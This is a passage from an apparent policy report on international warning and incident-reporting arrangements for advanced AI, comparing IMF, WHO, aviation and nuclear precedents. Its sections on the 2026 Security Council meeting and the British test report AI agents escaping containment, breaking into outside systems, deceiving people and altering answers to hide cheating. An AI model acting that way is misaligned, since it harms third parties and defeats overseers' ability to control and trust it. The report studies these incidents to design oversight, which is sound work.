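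The two organisations prepare their halves separately. A temporary team writes the IMF's half outside the usual departments and without the usual internal review. It answers only to the First Deputy Managing Director, who gives the presentation. The FSB builds its half from its members' analysis and circulates it to its whole committee on vulnerabilities, so that members can object before the committee's chair presents it. *Multilateral Surveillance*, part of a 2019 evaluation by the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, found that the IMF's half started lively discussions more often than the FSB's. Much of the FSB's audience already knew the material. Clearing the text with members probably prevented errors, but it also gave the ministers' officials the material in advance.

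The IMF team's best-known success came in April 2013, when it discussed what might happen once central banks withdrew the emergency support they had given economies after the financial crisis. A month later the Federal Reserve hinted at doing so, and investors sold bonds and emerging-market currencies in what became known as the taper tantrum. The IMF's public report on financial stability, which several departments review, covered that danger only afterward. It was also late in covering the financial effects of the 2014 fall in oil prices and the 2015 turbulence in Chinese markets. Still, one success is weak evidence that small, unreviewed teams spot risks earlier, and because the team's briefings are confidential, outsiders cannot count the warnings that came to nothing.

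Publishing also drew complaints. French and German officials disliked what the public report said about their banks' profits, and Chinese officials objected to its analysis of lending outside the regular banking system. Some officials asked to see difficult passages in advance to correct mistakes, while others thought this would weaken the report.

The evaluators' evidence on the briefings' influence is favourable but weak. More than 90% of the country representatives' offices at the IMF that expressed a view said their authorities found the briefings useful. Topics from the briefings also appeared later in the IMF's public reports and work programme. None of this shows that a finance ministry changed a policy because of what its minister heard. In 2018, nine years after the exercise began, a group of eminent persons appointed by the G20 suggested that the sessions should lead to discussion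 of concrete actions against the risks.

Secrecy also limited its reach. Fewer than a third of the IMF's member countries have direct access to the briefings, and even in those countries most senior officials do not know what the speakers said. The problem would be worse for an AI version, because the countries without access would often be those least able to discover a danger themselves. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. If a briefing covered a flaw in a widely used model, the organisers would need a less detailed version ready to send to everyone else the same day.

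### The health emergency of January 2020

The World Health Organization (WHO) issues its warnings of health emergencies publicly. Under the International Health Regulations, a binding treaty that nearly every state has joined, the Director-General consults a committee of outside experts and may then declare a public health emergency of international concern. The event must be extraordinary, threaten other countries through the spread of disease and potentially require a coordinated response. The recommendations that accompany a declaration are advice, which governments can legally disregard. The declaration is therefore a good case for judging what a warning can achieve without legal force.

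The committee first discussed the new coronavirus on 22 and 23 January 2020, and its members disagreed about whether it was an emergency yet. They also complained that the Regulations let them choose only between a full emergency and nothing, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. When they met again on 30 January, there were 98 known cases and no deaths in 18 countries outside China. The Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the emergency that day. WHO advised countries to prepare to find cases, isolate patients and trace their contacts, and did not recommend restricting travel or trade.

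Most governments waited to act, and the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, led by Helen Clark of New Zealand and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf of Liberia, concluded in May 2021 that February 2020 had been a lost month. It found that too many countries had chosen to wait and see until patients began to fill their hospitals. The panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency declaration by 22 January, so WHO could have given notice about a week earlier. But an extra week would have made little difference to governments that did not act for the next six weeks. On 11 March, with about 118,000 cases in 114 countries, Tedros called the outbreak a pandemic. The word had no legal effect under the Regulations at the time, yet many governments acted in the days that followed.

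The 2020 declaration was the sixth since 2009, and most rich countries had come through the other five without much harm. The first, over swine flu, had left governments with large stocks of unwanted vaccine. By contrast, several Asian governments that had fought SARS in 2003 or MERS in 2015 moved quickly in January 2020. They had plans and laboratories ready, and their voters remembered the earlier outbreaks. The effects of experience and preparation are hard to separate here, but a standing body can at least help with preparation. The reviewers recommended that WHO tell countries, on the day of a declaration, what action to take and who should take it.

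### How many false alarms are worth having

A warning system that never raised a false alarm would have to wait until the danger was nearly certain, when a warning would be of little use. A calculation with invented numbers gives a rough idea of how many false alarms a sensible government should tolerate.

Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening in any year. An alarm sounds before 80% of disasters, and it also sounds in 10% of the years when no disaster comes. Over 1,000 years the average result would be:

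| | Disaster | No disaster | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| No alarm | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 alarms, 16 come before a real disaster, so the chance of a disaster after an alarm is about 14%. This surprises people who have just heard that the alarm catches 80% of disasters. It happens because quiet years are 49 times as common as disastrous ones, so even a modest error rate in quiet years produces most of the alarms.

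Suppose that precautions cost 1 unit and prevent a disaster that would cost 50. They are worth taking whenever the chance of disaster is above 2%, because the expected loss (the chance multiplied by 50) is then more than 1. At 14%, the government spends 1 to avoid an expected loss of 7.

Over the 1,000 years, a government that never took precautions would lose 1,000 units, or 50 in each of 20 disasters. One that took precautions every year would also spend 1,000. A government that took them only after an alarm would spend 114 and lose 200 in the four disasters that came without warning, or 314 in total. Acting on the alarms would therefore save more than two-thirds of the cost, even though six in seven of them are false.

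The result holds under some less favorable assumptions, but not if the precaution is much more expensive. If precautions prevented only half the damage, acting would be worthwhile when the chance of damage exceeded 4%. If the alarm sounded in half of all quiet years, it would still indicate a chance of about 3%, just enough to justify the full precaution. But if acting cost 10 units instead of 1, the chance would have to exceed 20%, and the sensible response to this alarm would be to do nothing.

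Nobody knows the real figures for AI, because there is no long record of disasters from which to estimate a yearly chance. The calculation is still useful because it separates how likely the disaster is from how much the proposed precaution costs, two questions that are often confused in debate. A minister who thinks a catastrophe is improbable may still have good reason to accept a cheap measure.

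### Why leaders stop listening

With the same numbers, a minister who serves for four years has about a 34% chance of hearing a false alarm and a 6% chance of hearing a true one. The first six alarms have a 40% chance of all being false. Anyone who judges the system by a few years of experience will usually conclude that it does not work.

The same thing seems to happen with the public. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States with different rates of false tornado warnings. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths when a tornado struck. The effect on ministers could be smaller, because they have advisers and more time to decide than someone in a tornado's path.

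Leaders also have their own reasons not to act on a warning. Precaution costs money now, from the minister's own budget, while the disaster may fall in a successor's term. If the precaution works, voters see an expense and no disaster. The IMF's evaluators had a similar problem judging warnings in the public stability report that had not come true, because they could not rule out that some had led governments to prevent the danger.

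Graded alert levels match the strength of the alarm to the cost of the response. If the example had a second, higher level that sounded before half of all disasters and in only 1% of quiet years, it would sound about 20 times in 1,000 years, and about half of those alarms would be real. That share is well above the 20% needed to justify the precaution that costs 10. Years with only the lower alert would carry a risk of about 6%, which is enough to justify the precaution that costs 1 but not the one that costs 10. For AI, a standing body might ask governments and companies to search their logs and put staff on call at the lower level, and to suspend AI agents' access to critical infrastructure at the higher one.

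Warning levels can also lose their meaning. From 2002 to 2011 the US government published a five-colour scale of the terrorist threat, and it never went below yellow, the middle colour. Its replacement used alerts that expired unless officials gave new reasons to extend them. In 2009, WHO's six pandemic phases measured how far a flu had spread but not how severe it was, so WHO declared the highest phase for a disease that turned out to be mild in most patients. Governments have since added a new level to the International Health Regulations, the "pandemic emergency", which took effect in September 2025. It sits above the existing "public health emergency of international concern", although WHO's emergency committee on the new coronavirus had asked in January 2020 for a level below it.

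### The Security Council meeting of September 2026

On 23 September 2026, four outside speakers warned the UN Security Council about the dangers of advanced AI. France called the meeting as the Council's president for that month. The speakers were Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Hugging Face (Clément Delangue).

The warnings to the UN Security Council followed several recent incidents. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio told the ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents during the five-day break-in in July. OpenAI had confirmed that its agents were also involved in a May incident at the software library RubyGems. Anthropic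 had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached outsiders' real systems during tests. An intrusion into Australia's health database became public while the Council was meeting. *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (Reuters, 2026) dates the intrusion to June, three months earlier.

The speakers agreed on much of the danger, but each made their own requests, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists.

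| Speaker | Main danger | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, loss of control | A common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism, agreements to promote AI that is safe by design |
| Altman | Losing meaningful human control | Common standards for measuring capabilities and risks, fast incident reporting, secure channels for sharing vulnerabilities |
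| Amodei | Biological weapons, loss of control | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, ways to verify commitments, common tests, notification of serious incidents |
| Delangue | Powerful AI in the hands of a few companies, countries or attackers | Standards for disclosing incidents, mandatory sharing of full records of what agents did, more open-source tools |

All four wanted governments or companies to share more about incidents. Their other requests ranged from ones almost any state could accept, such as the ban on biological weapons, to ones that would need new national laws. The speakers also disagreed on how to warn leaders. Delangue cautioned against fear and science-fiction imagery, while at the same meeting the French foreign minister compared AI to HAL 9000, the computer that kills its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

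The meeting had strong indicators and a prominent audience, but few of the other steps of a warning. It had no agreed trigger and took place because France chose the subject for its month in the chair. The requests, as the news agencies reported them, had no deadlines. Bengio's position was also awkward because he co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, which avoids recommending policies, and he was asking governments for several. Listeners could easily have mistaken his personal advice for the findings of all 40 panel members. Bengio acknowledged that some people suspect the companies of using warnings as marketing, and answered that independent experts had confirmed the agents' behaviour. That is a good answer about the incidents, but it does not settle what governments should do about them.

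Council members disagreed more about the remedy than about the danger. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*, report that the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the Council could not ignore the executives "because they are right". Miliband promised to make control of AI central to the UK's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. Kratsios, speaking for the United States, objected to global governance and replied that such worries were no reason to pause development. The day before, President Trump had said the United States would reject efforts to control the technology.

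China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned countries against forming technological cliques and urged them to promote open-source models, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). Russia's representative agreed that humans must stay in control of AI but wanted each state to set its own controls, according to *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese news report on the meeting (尚 and 谭, 2026). Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States can each veto a Security Council resolution, so a joint demand on developers was unlikely.

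Governments took some steps after the meeting, but it is hard to credit the meeting for them. That same week the United States and China reached their narrow deal on AI incidents, which resembles the notification system Amodei had requested. But the US Treasury secretary had said before Xi Jinping's visit that the two countries were discussing one. The September call for mandatory testing, led by Norway and Finland, grew from 22 signatories to 32 states and the European Commission by 20 November. The new signatories may have been responding to the speakers in New York or to news of the break-ins.

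Guterres did not set a deadline until November, when he used a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, to call for a risk framework within a year. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments too often "are playing catch-up". The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the proposed framework as neither a treaty nor regulation, according to Global Issues. Countries would use it to build their own safety arrangements.

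The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome. Xinhua reports that the summit's call to action urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Those countries need the means to test models and respond to incidents, but this investment would not directly restrain the companies whose agents had escaped.

### Whether another warning would help

Leaders have already heard about AI many times. The UN Security Council held its first formal meeting on the subject in July 2023 and a second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). At a debate in September 2025, Britain's then deputy prime minister, David Lammy, said that the world was "about to be flooded with super-powerful AI", as the United Nations recorded. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired*, published in September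 2026, argues that the Council has most of the machinery to deal with AI but lacks the political will to adapt it. If so, a new body would be adding more warnings to those that leaders already ignore.

The invented numbers help show how this can happen even when leaders believe the warning. Suppose a leader expects to bear only 5 of the 50 units of damage personally, in lost votes or reputation, but the full cost of the precaution. Acting is then worthwhile for the leader only if the chance of disaster is above 20%. If an alarm means the chance is 14%, acting is worthwhile for the country but not for the leader, and repeating the alarm doesn't change the leader's incentive.

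The usual reply is that a shared official warning makes inaction harder to excuse. In the example, if the leader expected to bear 10 units after ignoring a warning on the public record, the threshold would fall to 10% and the leader would act. *Aware but Unwired* offers some support, arguing that when states repeat ideas such as "meaningful human control" in debates and resolutions, opposing positions become harder to defend, and the ideas may in time become customary law. But this process is slow, and the argument is about norms in general more than how a leader responds to a particular warning.

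The official global warning on 30 January 2020 did not stop most governments from waiting, but it gave later reviewers a fixed date from which to count the delay. Without that date, they would have found it much harder to say that countries had lost the month of February. This accountability came more than a year late, too late to help with that disaster. A body that asked each government for its response within, say, 30 days and published the answers would bring some of that accountability early enough to make a difference.

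Embarrassment has little effect on a government that openly rejects the remedy rather than making excuses, as Kratsios did for the United States in the Council. Yet the same administration was willing to talk to China about notifying each other of incidents, which demanded little of the United States and served its own security. A body that wants a reluctant government to act on its warnings would do better to start with a measure like this than with a list that also includes licensing and global standards.

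## Reporting serious incidents across borders

An incident report lets people guard against a failure that has already happened to someone else. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly survived. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

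Companies that test AI agents can miss each other's lessons in the same way. In 2026 Anthropic found that its models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations during security exercises. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the earliest incident happened in April, and Anthropic disclosed the incidents at the end of July. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misconfigured test environment at an outside firm, a fault that any other client of that firm would want to hear about quickly.

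### What an incident system needs

Designers of a reporting system must first define an incident. The OECD's 2024 definition covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard", a category that includes most near misses.

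A definition that requires harm is easy to defend, but it would leave out the United crew. The alternative is a list of events that people report whatever the outcome, such as an agent entering a system without permission or a thief copying a model's weights (the numbers that make it work). Any list will miss new kinds of events, so it needs a general clause to cover them. The list should also include events during testing, because several of the worst intrusions of 2026 happened in tests.

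The recipient can then use a severity scale to decide which reports to read first. A scale that measures only damage gives every near miss a zero, so a good scale also counts the safeguards that were left when the event stopped. People will often get the first rating wrong. Japan's regulator rated the Fukushima accident 4 out of 7 in March 2011, then raised it to 5, and then to 7 a month after the accident.

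The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposed mandatory reporting of serious incidents within about 72 hours. It launched the proposal in Geneva on 6 July 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Strategic Foresight Group Unveils AI Report* (2026). A standing body without binding rules could only ask for reports within that time, unless its members wrote the deadline into their own laws.

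Three days is a reasonable compromise for reporting a serious incident. A shorter deadline produces reports full of guesses, and a longer one leaves more time for the same fault to cause harm elsewhere. European aviation law gives airlines 72 hours to report to the authorities, and New York's 2025 law gives frontier developers the same. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours when people are in imminent danger. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 for some other harms. An international body could get most of the benefit of both short and long deadlines by asking for a few lines within 72 hours and a full report a month later.

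The rule must also state when the reporting period starts. If it had started with the event, reports on Anthropic's April incidents would have been about three months overdue before anyone knew the incidents had happened. Starting it at discovery is fairer, but it rewards companies for not looking for incidents. A body could offset this by asking developers how often they search their old test records.

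How much people report depends on who receives the report. After the TWA crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots hesitated to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the programme the following year. A neutral international office would probably be told more about AI incidents than a national regulator would, although the regulator could act on a report at once.

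People and companies that report incidents also need protection, but an engineer who reports an employer's failure needs a different kind than a company that reports its own. A standing body can promise to keep names secret, but only governments can promise not to prosecute or fine. A UN body would have an advantage because a 1946 convention makes documents held by the UN inviolable, so national courts cannot seize them, though they could still seize the company's own copy.

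Finally, the system needs a rule on what becomes public, preferably one known to everyone before the first report arrives. If staff decide case by case, every company will argue for an exception. The rule also has to keep incident reporting separate from public exposure, because few companies will confide in an office that may soon name them.

### How aviation, nuclear power and the OECD do it

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million reports since 1976. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics describe what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove the names before adding reports to a public database. If the reporter broke a rule by accident and files within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which go to investigators. Airlines and regulators have learned much from these reports, but the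 number of reports does not measure how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

An annex to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that established the International Civil Aviation Organization, sets out a more formal process for accidents. The country where an aircraft crashes notifies the countries that registered, operated, designed and built it. Investigators, who work to prevent another accident rather than assign blame, aim to issue a preliminary report in 30 days and a final one within a year.

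Nuclear power has both a voluntary scale for rating incidents and a binding treaty, and people easily confuse the two. The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), created in 1990, runs from 0 to 7, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. Raters consider the effects on people and the environment, the state of the barriers inside the plant and the safeguards that remained. Countries that use the scale agree to report events at level 2 or above to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, within 24 hours, but this agreement is not legally binding.

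The legal duty comes from the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in September 1986. The Soviet Union had admitted the Chernobyl accident that April only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout two days later. Under the convention, a state must notify countries that may be affected "forthwith" if radioactive material has crossed or may cross a border in dangerous amounts. The treaty sets no specific deadline, and the IAEA cannot fine a state that fails to report. States may also choose whether to report accidents with nuclear weapons. Still, neighbouring countries can eventually detect radiation from an unreported accident, whereas an AI agent's intrusion may leave no trace that they can measure.

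The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which opened in November 2023, gathers incidents from the news, so it does not depend on anyone submitting reports. Its software scans more than 150,000 English-language news articles a day, picks out those about AI incidents and hazards, and groups and classifies them in a public database. This is cheap and needs no company's consent. But the monitor finds only what journalists have covered, it favours events that English-language outlets consider newsworthy, and a rise in its counts may reflect more news coverage rather than more harm.

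In February 2025 the OECD added a common reporting framework, a template that governments can adopt for their own reporting systems. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, including what happened, how severe it was and what kind of AI system was involved. The framework creates no duty to report and no confidential office to receive reports. It would let officials in two countries compare records, which is useful if both countries collect them.

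| | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Binding? | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's aviation system | People who work in aviation | NASA | Ten days to qualify for protection | No | Reports without names |
| Nuclear event scale | National officials | IAEA | 24 hours for level 2 or above | No | The rating and a short description |
| Nuclear notification treaty | The state responsible for the facility | Affected states and the IAEA | "Forthwith" | Yes | Whatever the state does not give in confidence |
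| OECD monitor | Nobody; software reads the news | Anyone | None | No | The whole database |

A standing body on AI would do best to follow the aviation model for near misses and the nuclear model for emergencies. NASA's system would be hard to copy exactly, because it protects individuals who are hard to identify among hundreds of thousands of colleagues. With only a handful of frontier developers, reports would be easier to trace, and each developer has lawyers who worry about lawsuits.

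### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The narrow deal that the United States and China reached in September 2026 began as an American proposal. According to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and left out export controls on chips. ABC News' *Bessent* (2026) describes it as covering AI incidents that could threaten national security.

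The United States and China published nearly identical statements, each two or three sentences long, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The statements set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, and said both leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) calls it AI throughout. The next exchange is due "by" November in the American text and "in" November in the Chinese one.

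Neither text defines an incident. The White House also dropped the proposal's limit to national security, which makes the channel either broader or just vaguer. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what kinds of notification each side would give.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the governments to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He described the channel as a way for either government to alert the other swiftly to a serious incident involving its own models. This slightly narrows the range of incidents that would prompt an alert, and apparently excludes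 a criminal group's use of a model from a third country. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that Bessent gave no start date and no details of how officials would handle an alert.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might stifle it. China's account describes no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This agreement is about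 weapons, so it adds nothing to the incident channel even if both sides keep to it.

The public record therefore leaves out most of what a duty officer would need to know:

- what event triggers a message, and who decides that it has happened
- which office sends and receives messages, and whether anyone is there at night
- how soon the other side must acknowledge a message and answer questions
- what the receiving government should do, or refrain from doing, in the meantime

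EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The governments may have settled some of these points in private. If so, the officials involved know the procedure, but companies don't know what to report to them.

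Older crisis lines show why such routine details matter. Washington and Moscow opened their hotline in 1963, and operators exchanged test messages every hour. By contrast, when the US shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. A crisis line is of little use if either side can decide not to answer during a crisis. A commitment to acknowledge every message within an hour and hold a monthly drill would take very few resources and reveal no secrets.

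It is also unclear where the channel belongs. China's commerce ministry said the first AI dialogue had taken place within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials meet often, which helps, but a tariff dispute could then interrupt safety talks. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that the two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication. An AI agent that breaks into a power company's network may look like a military cyberattack in its first hours, so officials on the trade and military channels would need to talk to each other.

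### Two parties or many

A two-party channel suits an emergency in which one government might blame the other. Researchers at Tsinghua CISS, a security-studies centre in Beijing, warn that current mistrust could easily lead governments to read AI-enabled cyber incidents as deliberate escalation. A quick message such as "this was our developer's test, and we have stopped it" might prevent that, but would be much harder to send to dozens of governments at once. Two governments can also agree on a procedure faster than 193, and the United States and China have most of the world's AI computing power.

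A channel for reporting incidents between governments depends on the relationship it is supposed to steady. American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings calls the meeting a mismatch because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. The channel did not survive the change of government in Washington, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* blames this mainly on how the American side had staffed it. A standing body with its own permanent staff could keep a channel open through an election, but it could not make a new government use that channel.

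A two-party channel also leaves out victims in other countries. Australia owned the health database that OpenAI's agent entered in June, and Hugging Face serves users everywhere. Neither Australia nor a small country running the same software would receive a message sent between the United States and China. The two governments could also agree to keep an embarrassing incident quiet, and no neutral office would have a record of it.

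Systems with many members have the opposite faults. Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely, so reporters leave out more, and the members take longer to agree on definitions. The two designs can be combined. The affected governments could exchange a private notice immediately, and a standing body could send all its members a shorter version a few days later, once the danger of misunderstanding had passed. The September texts do not rule this out, but the United States might reject it as "global governance", although warning other countries about a fault imposes no rules on them.

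### The British test of July 2026

From 25 to 28 July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the cybersecurity abilities of advanced models. It had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the usual filters. During one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real public software project and tried to deceive people connected with it. The attempts failed. AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, reports 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 test attempts and no known real-world harm.

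On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic, and staff began investigating within minutes. They declared a security incident and stopped all related tests. The institute told the public seven days later, on 4 August. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded the same day that it wanted to work with the institute to learn more, so Anthropic knew by then at the latest. This was quick and open by the standards of the industry, and no international rule required any of it. The Record noted that this and similar announcements had raised questions about disclosure standards and liability.

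If systems like those described above had covered the test, they would have required quite different things.

| Kind of system | Who would have told whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| A 72-hour duty | The tester or the developer would have told the standing body | 31 July, counting from discovery |
| Confidential reporting, as in aviation | Any member of staff could have told a neutral office | 7 August, to qualify for protection |
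| A severity scale, as in nuclear power | The British government would have told an international agency | 29 July, if it rated the event high enough |
| A notification treaty, as in nuclear power | Britain would have told the affected countries | At once, but only if serious harm abroad was possible |
| The OECD monitor | Nobody | After the news coverage of 4 August |
| The US–China channel | The United States might have told China | No deadline |

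A reporting deadline that ran from the event rather than its discovery would have expired on 28 July, the day the institute noticed it. A duty that applied only to developers might not have covered the event, because a government body was running the model. Under the OECD's definitions, the event was probably a hazard rather than an incident, since it did no known harm. The US–China channel did not exist yet, and Britain, which had the best information, isn't a party to it.

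On a scale like the one used for nuclear events, this event would probably score low for damage and higher for lost safeguards. The institute had removed some safeguards itself, and its monitoring caught the activity only on the last of the four days. After that, the outcome depended largely on the people the model was trying to deceive. A reader told only that there was "no harm" would not learn any of this.

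At the time of the first report, in August, the institute did not know how far the model had understood that it was dealing with real people. Finding out would take longer than other developers could wait, since they needed the notice quickly to check their own test environments. A single deadline would sacrifice either speed or the answer, so a standing body would do better to ask for a quick first report and later updates.

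Anthropic's incidents are another reason to ask for updates. It reported three on 30 July, but its later review covered four. For the review, it scanned its old test transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged. The review found no other cases as severe. OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in on 21 July, nine days before Anthropic's announcement and two weeks before the institute's. The timing suggests that one disclosure encourages others to look for incidents and disclose them, though three cases are too few to prove it.

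### Secrets and weaknesses

Companies and security agencies object that a report can itself do harm. It may describe a method attackers can copy or a weakness nobody has fixed yet, and it may tell a rival how a developer trains and tests its models. A central archive of such reports would attract intelligence services. The fear is reasonable, since hackers broke into an American government system that held security information about chemical plants in January 2024.

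The usual proposal is to remove technical detail and give each recipient only what it needs. Cybersecurity teams already do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels run from "red", for named recipients only, to "clear", for anyone. For the British test, the public would learn that a model had acted against a real project and that the tests had stopped. Other developers and safety institutes would learn which test conditions allowed it and how monitoring detected it. The project's maintainers and the website that hosted it would get the account names and code they needed to search for. The full transcripts could stay with the institute, so the central archive would hold no instructions worth stealing.

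Organisations already publish useful incident reports that withhold some details. Anthropic did not name the three organisations whose systems its models had entered. The institute named Mythos 5 but not the other five models it had tested, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Readers could still learn that a test with internet access needs closer supervision.

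However, removing names works less well in AI than in aviation. Anyone who follows the news would know that a report about "a large American developer whose agents broke into a platform for AI models" refers to OpenAI. Removing detail also makes a report less useful, because a government cannot search its logs for an intrusion described only as "unauthorised access". A company that chooses what to remove can also hide an embarrassing fact by calling it a security risk. Somebody outside the company, such as a national safety institute, should therefore see the full report and confirm that the short version is fair.

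Tiers do not solve the problem between rivals. American officials will not send China the details of an unfixed weakness in an American model under any label, and Chinese officials will be just as careful. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in EconoTimes, suggests that the two countries start with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information. That would be enough for the most important message in the first hour, in which one country needs to tell the other only that an incident has happened, that it was not an attack and whom to call. Concern about sensitive details is therefore a poor reason to withhold this notice, even though it justifies restricting the full technical account.

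## Publicly exposing irresponsible actors: procedure and evidence from other fields

Public exposure is close to the opposite of confidential incident reporting, because it penalizes an actor only when outsiders learn the actor's name and react. Publication has almost no effect on the actor if nobody reacts, and a wrong finding harms the actor before anyone can correct it.

### From a written standard to a published name

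A standing body that wants to name developers who release frontier models without testing them properly needs a written standard, which it should adopt before anyone looks at a particular developer. "Give an AI safety institute 30 days with the finished model before release" is a better standard than "test responsibly" because two strangers could check it and reach the same answer. Adopting the standard first protects developers from a rule that a rival or a hostile government wrote to catch them. The drawback of precision is that a developer can obey the letter of this rule while giving the institute too few accounts to run its tests.

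Staff then collect evidence about every developer the standard covers, on the same schedule. If they investigated only after complaints, whoever complained most would choose the targets. Staff should also have two independent sources for any damaging claim, because rivals can forge documents and former employees can misremember.

Before anyone decides on a grade, the developer sees the draft findings and has, say, 30 days to answer. This is the easiest way to guard against false accusations, because the developer often knows things outsiders do not, such as that a different institute ran the test. Staff should correct factual errors and print the developer's reply, but not bargain over the grade.

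The people who collected the evidence may have come to believe in their case, so others should do the grading. None of the graders should come from the developer's country or work for a competitor. Several grades are fairer than a pass or a fail because they can distinguish a developer that gave the institute 25 days of access from one that refused access. Graders who compare all the borderline cases in one sitting will find it harder to be strict with an adversary's company and lenient with an ally's.

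The body should fix the publication date a year ahead, so that no government can time a bad grade for the week of a trade negotiation. It should publish every developer's grades, good or bad, along with the evidence. Developers with good grades then have something to lose, and readers can check that similar conduct earned similar grades.

A developer with a bad grade needs to know from the first day how to get off the list. If there is no way off, it gains nothing by reforming because its reputation is already lost. Re-examination should rest on new evidence, such as a test of the next model, so that the body does not reward a policy the developer has not put into practice. An entry should also lapse if the body fails to re-examine it within a fixed time. Appeals should go to people who took no part in the original decision.

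### Naming a state and naming a company

A finding against a state usually concerns its laws and how officials apply them, which reviewers can study by reading statutes and interviewing people. To make a finding against a company, however, they must establish what it did, and the company often has the only records.

Naming a state can hurt every business and resident in it, including those who did nothing wrong. This is partly intended, since they may press their government to reform. Naming a company puts more of the harm on the people who made the decision, and its customers can go elsewhere. *Politics by Number* (Kelley and Simmons, 2015) notes that Greenpeace publishes a blacklist of fishing operations it considers irresponsible and asks consumers to boycott their products.

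States and companies also defend themselves differently. A state can block a decision that needs consensus, withhold its contributions or leave the organisation. A company can sue for defamation, unless the body has legal immunity as the UN does. It can also move the activity into a renamed subsidiary. A body that names companies therefore needs lawyers, and it should list both the subsidiary and its parent company. Sometimes it could fairly name both a company and a state, for example when a developer skips a test that its government had promised to require.

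### How the Financial Action Task Force lists countries

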